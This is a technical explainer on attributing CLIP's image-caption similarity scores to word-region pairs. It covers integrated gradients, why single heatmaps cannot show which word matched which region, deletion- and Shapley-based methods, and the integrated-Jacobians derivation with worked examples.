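# Second-order attributions linking caption words to image regions in dual encoders

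## How CLIP scores a caption against an image, and what a heatmap of the score shows

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that returns one number for how well a picture and a text match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it at OpenAI. CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the picture into a vector, another turns the text into a vector of the same length, and the score compares the two. Because the networks run separately, a search engine can compute the vectors of millions of pictures once, store them, and compare each new query's vector with them. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) notes that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder and that many language models that accept pictures use its image encoder. OpenCLIP, SigLIP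 and SigLIP2 are later models with the same design but different training data or a different training loss.

CLIP's score is a single number that doesn't show which parts of the image and caption produced it. Suppose CLIP gives a high score to a photograph of a dog on a lawn with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee". The score may be high because of the dog, the frisbee, or the lawn, since people often throw frisbees on lawns. Attribution methods divide the score among the parts of the input. First-order methods assign a share to each image region or each caption word, while second-order methods assign a share to each word-region pair. Both kinds build on how CLIP computes its score.

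### From a picture and a caption to two vectors

The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$.

The image encoder in these versions is a Vision Transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from text networks in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the encoder first turns the picture into one. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers), multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It also puts an extra vector, the class token,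 at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the picture. All 50 vectors pass through 12 layers. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token's vector, and a linear map turns it into the image's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers.

CLIP converts the caption to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. It adds one marker at the start and another at the end. Radford and colleagues give the maximum length as 76 tokens and later papers give 77, but the difference rarely matters because captions in the two datasets discussed below average 13.5 and 15.8 tokens by Lavoie and colleagues' count. A separate 12-layer transformer processes the tokens. CLIP keeps only the vector at the end marker, and another linear map turns that vector into 512 numbers.

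Each layer of both transformers has a self-attention step, in which the vector at one position takes in a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. In the image encoder, any position can draw on any other from the first layer, so the vector at one of the dog's patches may soon hold information about the lawn as well. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, describe the contents of different tokens as getting "increasingly mixed" from layer to layer. This mixing has limits, at least in language models. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that tokens mix heavily but remain largely identifiable, and that most of the context a token absorbs comes from its neighbours until the last layers. Local information may be harder to preserve in image encoders. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token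 Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes patch vectors that lose their local content because the network reuses them to store information about the whole image. A method that attributes a score to a patch using a late layer is therefore attributing it to a position whose vector may no longer represent only that patch's pixels. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, state this caveat about their own method.

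The text encoder also has a causal mask. *TextBoost* (2024) explains that the output at each token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "A dog is playing with frisbee", the vector at "frisbee" can carry information about the dog, but not vice versa. The end marker comes after every word, so CLIP can use its vector to represent the whole caption. Radford and colleagues chose the mask to keep the option of starting from a pretrained language model or adding language modelling as a second training task. They did not choose it because matching captions to images requires it.

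The mask affects what a word's vector can represent. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators and focuses on one whose main text encoder, T5, has no such mask. In the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector at "pool" came to represent a pool table. CLIP's encoder cannot make that mistake at "pool", because "table" comes later, but its vector at "table" could come to represent a pool table.

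Word order also affects the final embedding. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) argues that the mask lets information accumulate from the first token onwards, which biases the embedding towards early words. Lavoie and colleagues saw such a bias when they put copies of the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before captions, which made retrieval worse in CLIP and all three successors named above. They attribute much of the bias to training data full of short captions, so the mask may be only part of the cause.

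The two embeddings meet in the last step. Write $a$ for the picture, $b$ for the caption, $g$ for the image encoder and $h$ for the text encoder. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{g(a)\cdot h(b)}{\lVert g(a)\rVert\,\lVert h(b)\rVert}$$

CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so their cosine equals their dot product, which is found by multiplying each pair of matching coordinates and adding up the 512 products. With only two coordinates, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The encoders don't interact before this step, so changing the caption doesn't change the picture's vector, or vice versa.

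### What training rewards

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the model scores every picture against every caption, which makes more than a billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, the loss for picture $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

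where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that the model learns along with everything else. The other half of the loss does the same for each caption against all the pictures. The loss falls when the right caption's score rises above the scores of the wrong ones, and small leads count for a lot. Radford and colleagues let $1/\tau$ grow to at most 100, and at that setting a lead of 0.05 in cosine multiplies the odds in favour of the right caption over a given rival by $e^5$, or about 150. Only differences between scores enter the loss. A cosine of 0.3 therefore means little until one knows what other captions get for the same picture.

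CLIP's training uses no labels that link words to image regions. The team first trained a network to predict the words of each caption. It took three times as long to learn to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, as a simpler network that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive task made learning a further four times as efficient. The contrastive task is coarser, because the model has to work out only "which text as a whole is paired with which image".

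Any link between "frisbee" and the patches that show the frisbee is then a by-product, useful to the model only to the extent that it helps separate the right caption from the others in the batch. If no other caption mentions a frisbee, any image cue associated with the word, such as a lawn, may be enough to identify the right one. Finding out whether CLIP learns the finer link anyway requires a way to trace the score back to its inputs.

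### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines these contributions relative to a second input that stands for the absence of information, which the paper calls the baseline and this report calls the reference input. The paper suggests a black image as the reference for a picture, and zero vectors in place of the word vectors for a text. Moeller and colleagues, working with CLIP, use a black image and a row of padding tokens, the filler that normally follows a short text. The choice of reference affects the result, which is also a problem for the second-order method.

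In a linear model, each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. If $F(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is (1, 4), the first feature contributes 3 and the second contributes 8. In a deep network, the closest equivalent of a coefficient is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Some methods use the gradient alone to measure sensitivity. Others use gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, as in the linear case.

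Both can fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both methods give $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, looks at the whole way from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$. It moves all the features together along a straight line, averages the gradient over that line, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

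$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the credit is ½ × 2 = 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. It follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path. Completeness also provides a way to check the computed attributions, since a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the error is larger than that, more steps are needed.

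Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit and $x_2$ none, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from reference to input. Another method, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each of them a half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

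### Reading a heatmap

First-order methods can be applied to CLIP by holding the caption fixed and treating the score as a function of the image alone. Integrated gradients then gives a number for every colour value of every pixel. Adding these up within each patch gives one number per patch without changing the total, and a heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the image. Usually, red marks patches that raised the score and blue marks patches that lowered it. Holding the image fixed instead gives one number per token, which can be shown by shading the words.

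*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows both maps for the frisbee caption. The image map highlights the dog and the frisbee, and the darkest words in the caption map are "dog" and "frisbee". The method also uses gradients, but it weights the vectors inside the encoder's attention layers instead of integrating along a path. The paper also explains that the score uses only the class token from the last layer, so the gradient with respect to the final patch vectors is zero. A method that needs patch gradients must therefore take them from an earlier layer.

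A heatmap depends on the method as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues ran nine methods on the same picture and caption and got visibly different maps, some with hot spots in places unrelated to the text. Heat outside an object does not prove that a map is wrong, because the map is an estimate of what the score depended on, which need not be where the object is. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also received credit, and the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly. A heatmap also credits each patch for its match with the whole caption, so it does not show which word the patch matched.

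### Captioned pictures with boxes

To test attributions against human judgement, researchers need images with both captions and marked objects, and they most often use two collections. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced COCO, which has 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes and 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) added five captions per image by paying crowd workers to describe the important parts of each scene in at least eight words. The captions and object labels were collected separately, so the data doesn't link the word "dog" to the outline of the dog. Moeller and colleagues match caption words to object labels with a dictionary of synonyms for each object type.

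Flickr30k has 31,783 photographs, mainly of people and animals, and also has five captions for each. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) adds 275,775 boxes, each linked to the caption phrases that refer to it. A phrase such as "rainbow flags" may have several boxes, while "parade" has none.

Their annotators drew boxes for noun phrases. "An orange hat" gets a box around the hat but no separate mark for "orange", and a verb such as "playing" gets no mark. COCO's labels also name types of object. Agreement with these boxes is therefore evidence about nouns, and testing attributes, verbs and relations requires other data.

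## Why one heatmap cannot say which word matched which region

A heatmap for "A dog is playing with frisbee" may be bright over both the dog and the frisbee. The heatmap could look the same whether CLIP matched "dog" to the dog and "frisbee" to the frisbee or the other way around. This ambiguity comes from how CLIP computes the score and how few numbers a heatmap contains.

### The score is a sum over pairs

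Each of the 512 products in CLIP's score multiplies a number from the image's embedding by one from the caption's, so how much a patch adds to the score depends on the caption, and how much a word adds depends on the image.

A simplified model shows what this means for words and regions. Suppose the picture has two regions, one showing the dog and one showing the frisbee, and the caption has only the words "dog" and "frisbee". Suppose also that each encoder simply adds up one vector per part, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the regions and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the words. Leaving aside the scaling to length one, the score is

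$$(p_1+p_2)\cdot(w_1+w_2) = p_1\cdot w_1 + p_1\cdot w_2 + p_2\cdot w_1 + p_2\cdot w_2$$

Each of the four terms belongs to a pair of one region and one word, not to either alone. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) gives the same decomposition for a linear encoder that processes both inputs. For nonlinear encoders, the paper expands the score around a reference point, which can produce terms for single features. Those terms vanish in networks where doubling the input doubles the output, if the reference point is close to zero. CLIP's transformers don't have that property, so whether any credit goes to single words or patches depends on the reference inputs.

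In this model, the heatmap value of the dog region is $p_1\cdot w_1 + p_1\cdot w_2$, the sum of its terms over both words. This equals $p_1\cdot h$, where $h$ is the embedding of the whole caption. With integrated gradients on the real encoders, summing the pair contributions over the words also gives the heatmap, apart from a correction for the reference caption. Grad-ECLIP, the heatmap method of Zhao and colleagues, doesn't compute such a sum explicitly, but its formula uses the caption only through the finished embedding. It also sets negative values to zero, so its map leaves out regions that lowered the score.

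*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes further and calls integrated gradients "not applicable to dual encoders", because the score comes from interactions between two inputs. That is too strong, since the method works when the caption is held fixed, but it can't produce the separate map for each word that a gaze study needs. In visual world experiments, people look at a scene while they listen to speech, so predicting where they look when they hear "frisbee" requires a map for that word.

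### Three tables with the same sums

The four terms fit into a table with one row per region and one column per word. Here are three possible tables, with the dog region in the top row and "dog" in the left column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3\\0.3&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0.15\\0.15&0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

In the left table, each word matches its own object. In the middle one, "dog" matches the frisbee and "frisbee" matches the dog. In the right one, both words match both regions equally. In all three, every row and every column adds up to 0.3, and the score is 0.6. The row sums are the image heatmap, so the heatmap is the same whether the model matches the words correctly, swaps them or can't tell the objects apart.

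All three tables can even come from the same pair of embeddings. Suppose the regions have the vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). If "dog" has the vector (0.5, 0) and "frisbee" has (0, 0.5), the result is the left table. Exchanging the two word vectors gives the middle table, and giving both words (0.25, 0.25) gives the right one. The caption's embedding is (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases. A method that uses the caption only through its embedding therefore cannot distinguish them, however well it analyses the image encoder. To distinguish them, a method has to analyse the text encoder as well or change the caption.

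For any number $t$, the table with $0.3-t$ on the diagonal and $t$ elsewhere also has the same sums. Contributions can be negative. When Moeller and colleagues computed them between a word and a different object in the same picture, 65.6% were below zero. So $t$ is not restricted to the range from 0 to 0.3, and a region's heatmap value does not limit how strongly it can match a word. With $t=-0.2$, the matching pairs get 0.5 and the mismatched pairs get −0.2, so each match is stronger than the heatmap value of its region. A region can also have a heatmap value of zero because a strong match with one word cancels a strong mismatch with another.

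The gap widens quickly with size. A table with $m$ patches and $n$ tokens has $mn$ entries, but the row and column sums supply only $m+n-1$ independent numbers, because both sets of sums must add up to the same total. That leaves $(m-1)(n-1)$ entries undetermined, which is one for the two-by-two table. With the 196 patches of ViT-B/16, a caption of 10 tokens gives 1,960 pairs but only 205 independent sums, leaving 1,755 entries undetermined. For 30 tokens, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, count 5,880 patch–token pairs, for which there are only 225 independent sums.

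### Adding a heatmap of the caption

Adding a second map over the words still does not show which word matched which region, because the caption map consists of the column sums, which were also identical in the three tables. Zhao and colleagues draw both maps for the frisbee caption and take the highlighted words to correspond to the highlighted regions, but readers supply that correspondence from knowing what dogs and frisbees look like. Zhao and colleagues leave the task of associating each important word with each important region to future work.

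The pairs can't be calculated from the two maps either. Dividing each region's credit among the words in proportion to the words' totals gives 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.15 for every pair in the example, whatever the true table was. A model that can't tell the objects apart would have this same table.

Paired maps are still useful for questions about the total score. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 people to judge which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without the maps to 80.0% with them. The study was small, with ten images, and people could do well at this task without knowing which word matched which region.

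Moeller and colleagues compute the whole table before drawing a heatmap. Their heatmaps can look much like the usual kind, but selecting "frisbee" in the caption shows only that word's column. For the three tables above, the column's values for the dog and frisbee regions would be (0, 0.3), (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.15), so a reader could tell the cases apart.

### Prompting with one word at a time

Another way to get a map per word is to give CLIP the single word "frisbee" as its caption, draw an ordinary heatmap, and repeat this for "dog". But each map then explains the score of a one-word caption rather than the full caption. The maps match the columns of the original table only if the text encoder's output for the full caption is the sum of its outputs for each word alone, as in the simplified model.

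A text encoder can represent a word differently in a caption than on its own. In "A man swings a bat", the word "swings" can help establish that the bat is sports equipment. The prompt "bat" lacks that context, so its heatmap may reflect a match with the animal. Some words, such as "with", hardly make sense as captions.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested how far CLIP departs from simple addition, using 5,000 pairs of nouns such as "bird" and "swamp". They embedded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", then measured the cosine between the third embedding and the sum of the first two. The average was 0.90 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 version and 0.87 for the larger ViT-L/14. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.99, and the language model BERT reached 0.79. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP's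 text encoder is highly additive and nearly matches Word2Vec.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the two one-noun prompts were already similar. Their average cosine was 0.61 in ViT-B/16, perhaps partly because they share the words "a photo of a". Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.61 each have a cosine of about 0.90 with their sum, so an encoder that ignored "swamp" and returned the embedding of "a photo of a bird" would have scored as well as CLIP did. In Word2Vec the nouns were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.03, so its score of 0.99 is much stronger evidence of addition.

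Even at face value, 0.90 leaves room for large errors. The part of the joint embedding that the sum doesn't account for has a length of about 0.44, while a score difference of only 0.05 can determine which of two captions ranks higher. The test also used bare lists of two nouns, where the words are likely to affect each other less than they would in a sentence with verbs and modifiers.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found a more careful sense in which CLIP embeddings are additive. They embedded structured sets of phrases, such as every combination of a few colours with a few objects, and looked for one vector per colour and one per object whose sums approximate the phrase embeddings. Such vectors often exist. The vector for "green" is the average embedding of the green phrases minus the average embedding of the whole set. They call these vectors "ideal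 words" and stress that they differ from the embeddings of the words alone. In their example, the phrase "green house" has a meaning of its own, which affects the ideal word for "green" when the set includes that phrase. So even when sums of ideal words approximate the phrase embeddings well, that doesn't justify using one-word prompts.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding the maps of two single words closely reproduces the map of the two-word phrase. One-word prompts may therefore be a reasonable shortcut for short, literal phrases. The only way to tell whether they are good enough for a given sentence is to compare their maps with contributions computed from that sentence.

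### Deleting a word and comparing the maps

A better test is to remove one word from the sentence. If the heat over the frisbee disappears when the word "frisbee" is removed, the model had matched the word to that region. This works perfectly in the simplified model. Without "frisbee", the three tables give heatmaps of (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.15, 0.15) for the dog and frisbee regions. Subtracting each from the original (0.3, 0.3) gives that table's column for "frisbee".

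It works because it is already a second-order method. The heatmap value of a patch measures how the score responds to that patch, and comparing the value with and without a word measures how the response depends on the word. If the heatmap itself comes from removing patches, the calculation uses four scores. Write $a_{-i}$ for the picture without patch $i$ and $b_{-j}$ for the caption without word $j$:

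$$\big[s(a,b)-s(a_{-i},b)\big]-\big[s(a,b_{-j})-s(a_{-i},b_{-j})\big]$$

In the simplified model this equals $p_i\cdot w_j$, the entry for that pair.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, turn the idea into a general method. A single deletion can mislead when words overlap. In "a puppy dog", removing either noun may leave the dog region as bright as before, because the other noun still matches it, and then neither gets credit. They therefore measure the effect of a word in the presence of every possible subset of the other words. Let $T$ be the set of $n$ tokens in the caption, and let $\phi_i(S)$ be the heatmap value of patch $i$ when only the tokens in $S$ remain. The contribution of token $j$ to that value is

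$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq T\setminus\{j\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big[\phi_i(S\cup\{j\})-\phi_i(S)\big]$$

The weights give equal importance to each size of subset. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Here the players are the words and the result is the patch's heatmap value. If the dog region has a value of 0.3 with either noun or both, and 0 with neither, each noun gets 0.15. The words' contributions add up to the original heatmap value minus the value with every word masked. A ten-token caption has 1,024 subsets, few enough to run them all.

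In a test with four pictures in a grid and one word for each, applying this procedure to Grad-ECLIP raised the share of credit on the correct word-region pairs from 0.25 to 0.84. A starting value of 0.25 is expected if all four words share one map with no negative values. The map's shares on the four pictures then add up to one, so the average share on the correct picture is a quarter.

Deleting a word can leave a strange caption, such as "A dog is playing with", and the score may change partly for that reason, although Baniecki and colleagues report that their CLIP results held up under different ways of masking. Deletion also removes the word's influence on how the encoder represents the other words, so the change in the map can include more than a direct match between the word and the patch.

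### When a single heatmap is enough

When a table has only one column, its row sums equal that column, so a heatmap for the prompt "frisbee" already shows which regions matched the word. The same is roughly true of "a photo of a frisbee" if the other words matter little. In a version of the grid test on ViT-B/32, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues found that heatmaps scored 0.61 to 0.70 with one named object, not far below the 0.73 to 0.83 of methods that compute pairs. With four named objects, heatmaps scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

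A single heatmap is also enough for a longer caption when the question is about the whole caption. Someone who suspects that CLIP recognises frisbee pictures by the grass can check how much of the total score comes from the grass. Finding out whether the grass matched "frisbee" or "playing" requires the table of word-region pairs. The table can always be reduced to a heatmap by adding up each region's entries across the words, so the main reason to compute only the heatmap is that it takes less computation.

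## Splitting the score into word-region contributions with integrated Jacobians

The simplified model in the previous section gave every region and every word its own vector. CLIP's encoders return only one vector per input, but integrated Jacobians recover a vector for each part from how the encoder's output changes as its input changes.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) derived the method in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* for models that compare two sentences using one encoder. Moeller and colleagues extended it to CLIP, which has a different encoder for each input. Lucas Möller is the first author of both papers and spells his name Moeller in the second. The code for the CLIP version is called exCLIP, and Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues call the method XCLIP.

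The method extends integrated gradients from one input to two, so there are two references and two straight paths.

### A difference of four scores

Write $r_a$ for the black reference picture and $r_b$ for the reference caption of padding tokens. From here on, $g$ and $h$ include the scaling to length one, so the score is simply $s(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b)$. Integrated gradients starts from the difference $F(x)-F(x')$. The counterpart for two inputs is

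$$D = s(a,b) - s(r_a,b) - s(a,r_b) + s(r_a,r_b)$$

This has the same form as the deletion test for one patch and one word, but it replaces the whole picture and the whole caption. It measures how much larger the score gain from using the real picture instead of a black one is with the real caption than with padding.

Any part of the score that depends on only one input cancels in $D$. Suppose CLIP gave bright pictures a bonus with every caption, including padding. The bonus would be added in $s(a,b)$ and subtracted in $s(a,r_b)$. $D$ therefore contains only the part of the score that the picture and the caption produce together. It equals the score itself only if the three terms with a reference in them add up to zero, a condition discussed in the next section.

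### Turning the difference into an integral

The fundamental theorem of calculus turns the difference between two values of a function into an integral of its derivative. To apply it to the caption, group the four terms in pairs:

$$D = \big[s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)\big]-\big[s(a,r_b)-s(r_a,r_b)\big]$$

Both brackets are values of the same function of the caption, $s(a,y)-s(r_a,y)$, first at $y=b$ and then at $y=r_b$. So $D$ is the integral of that function's derivative as $y$ moves from $r_b$ to $b$. The derivative is again a difference, this time between the pictures $a$ and $r_a$, so the theorem applies a second time:

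$$D=\sum_{i,j}\int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 s(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

Here $i$ indexes the numbers that make up the picture and $j$ those that make up the caption. The mixed second derivative measures how fast the effect of picture feature $i$ changes as caption feature $j$ changes. It is zero if neither feature alters the effect of the other. Möller and colleagues note that this starting point applies to any model with two inputs.

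### Why the integral splits in two

The next step works only for dual encoders. The score is a sum over the coordinates of the embeddings, $s(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(y)$. The picture's coordinate $g_k$ doesn't depend on the caption, and $h_k$ doesn't depend on the picture. The mixed derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial^2 s(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}=\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

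Each factor involves only one of the two inputs, so the double integral becomes a sum over $k$ of products of two single integrals. Only first derivatives remain, which neural-network software computes routinely.

Some other vision-language models have cross-attention layers, in which the vectors of one input draw on those of the other. Both $g_k$ and $h_k$ could then depend on both $x$ and $y$, and the product rule would give four terms for each $k$:

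$$\frac{\partial^2 g_k}{\partial x_i\partial y_j}h_k+\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}+\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}+g_k\frac{\partial^2 h_k}{\partial x_i\partial y_j}$$

The integrals would no longer separate. The double integral would still equal $D$, but computing it would take true second derivatives at every pair of points, one on the picture's path and one on the caption's. With 50 points on each path, that makes 2,500 pairs. A dual encoder needs only 100 points, 50 on each path.

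### The two integrated Jacobians

As in integrated gradients, the paths are straight lines:

$$x(\alpha)=r_a+\alpha(a-r_a),\qquad y(\beta)=r_b+\beta(b-r_b)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go from 0 to 1. Feature $i$ of the picture changes at the constant rate $(a-r_a)_i$, so this factor moves outside the integral. What stays inside is

$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad J^b_{kj}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial h_k(y(\beta))}{\partial y_j}\,d\beta$$

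An encoder's Jacobian is the table of the partial derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. $J^a$ is the image encoder's Jacobian averaged over the path from the black image to the picture, and $J^b$ is the same for the text encoder. The contribution of features $i$ and $j$ is then

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big[\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big](b-r_b)_j$$

This only rewrites the integral, so the contributions add up to $D$. The only error is numerical and comes from approximating each integral with an average over $N$ points.

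Regrouping the factors leads back to the simplified model. Let $p_i$ be the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is $(a-r_a)_iJ^a_{ki}$, and let $w_j$ be the vector whose $k$-th coordinate is $(b-r_b)_jJ^b_{kj}$. Then

$$A_{ij}=p_i\cdot w_j$$

Each coordinate of $p_i$ is an ordinary integrated-gradients attribution of the corresponding embedding coordinate. By completeness, the vectors $p_i$ add up to $g(a)-g(r_a)$ and the vectors $w_j$ add up to $h(b)-h(r_b)$. The change in each embedding is therefore a sum of one vector per part, even if the encoder is not additive.

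The vectors therefore depend on context. In "A man swings a bat", the vector for "bat" can reflect the sports equipment, unlike the embedding of "bat" alone. But all the words move away from padding together along the path, so $w_j$ is not the effect of adding the word to a finished sentence.

### A worked example

Two small encoders are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Let the picture and the caption have two features each, and let

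$$g(x)=(x_1^2,\;x_2),\qquad h(y)=(y_1,\;y_1y_2)$$

The score is $s=x_1^2y_1+x_2y_1y_2$. If every feature is 1, the score is 2. If the references are all zeros, any score computed with a reference is 0, so $D$ is also 2.

With one row per output and one column per input, the Jacobians are

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}=\begin{pmatrix}2x_1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\frac{\partial h}{\partial y}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\y_2&y_1\end{pmatrix}$$

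On the straight paths, both picture features equal $\alpha$ and both caption features equal $\beta$. The average of $2\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 1, and the average of $\beta$ is ½. This gives

$$J^a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^b=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Every feature travels a distance of 1, so the attribution matrix is the product of the two, with the first one transposed:

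$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries add up to 2, as they should. The first product in the score, $x_1^2y_1$, is worth 1 and involves only $x_1$ and $y_1$, so $A_{11}=1$. No product contains both $x_1$ and $y_2$, so $A_{12}=0$. The second product, $x_2y_1y_2$, is also worth 1, but it involves one picture feature and two caption features. The method splits it equally between the pairs $(x_2,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$.

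That split is a convention that comes from using a straight path. If the product were $x_2y_1y_2^2$, which also equals 1 here, the shares would be ⅓ and ⅔. Similarly, when two words affect the score only in combination, the table has no entry for the combination and divides its effect between the words.

The example also shows the benefit of integrating. With the derivatives at the end point alone, where every feature is 1, the Jacobians and their product are

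$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{end}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

These entries add up to 4, twice the score, because the slopes of $x_1^2$ and $y_1y_2$ at the end point are twice their averages along the path. For $x_1^2$, the slope is 2 at the end point and 1 on average. With $N$ evenly spaced points that include the end point, as in Moeller and colleagues' formula, the total is $2(N+1)/N$, which is 2.2 for 10 points and 2.04 for 50.

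### From single numbers to patches and tokens

So far, $i$ and $j$ have each stood for a single number. Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to vectors from the encoders' second-to-last hidden layer rather than to pixels. The path then runs between the vectors that the reference and the real input produce at that layer.

ViT-B/32 has 49 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, and the text encoder uses 512 numbers per token. With a ten-token caption, there are 37,632 image numbers and 5,120 text numbers, so a table of every pair would have about 193 million entries, too many to read. Because contributions are additive, summing the 768 × 512 entries for a patch and a token gives one contribution for that pair. It is faster to sum the vectors $p_i$ within each patch and the vectors $w_j$ within each token first, then take 490 dot products, which avoids computing the full table.

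The result is a table of height × width × tokens, here 7 × 7 × 10. At a hidden layer, the vectors for the class token and the caption's start and end markers also differ between the reference and the real input. Their entries count toward the total, although they don't correspond to any patch or word.

### Adding up the words gives a heatmap

Summing the table over all tokens leaves one number per patch. The previous section described the result as an ordinary heatmap apart from a correction, and the proof takes three steps. First, take everything that doesn't depend on $j$ out of the sum:

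$$\sum_jA_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\sum_kJ^a_{ki}\Big[\sum_jJ^b_{kj}(b-r_b)_j\Big]$$

Second, the bracket adds up the integrated-gradients attributions for the $k$-th coordinate of the caption's embedding. By completeness, it equals $h_k(b)-h_k(r_b)$. Third, this difference doesn't depend on the picture, so it can move inside the integral and under the derivative in $J^a$:

$$\sum_jA_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big[s(x(\alpha),b)-s(x(\alpha),r_b)\Big]d\alpha$$

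The right-hand side is the integrated-gradients map for the real caption minus the map for the reference caption. If a patch raises the score as much with padding as with the real caption, its two values cancel and its entries in the table sum to zero. Summing over patches instead gives the word map for the picture minus the word map for the black image.

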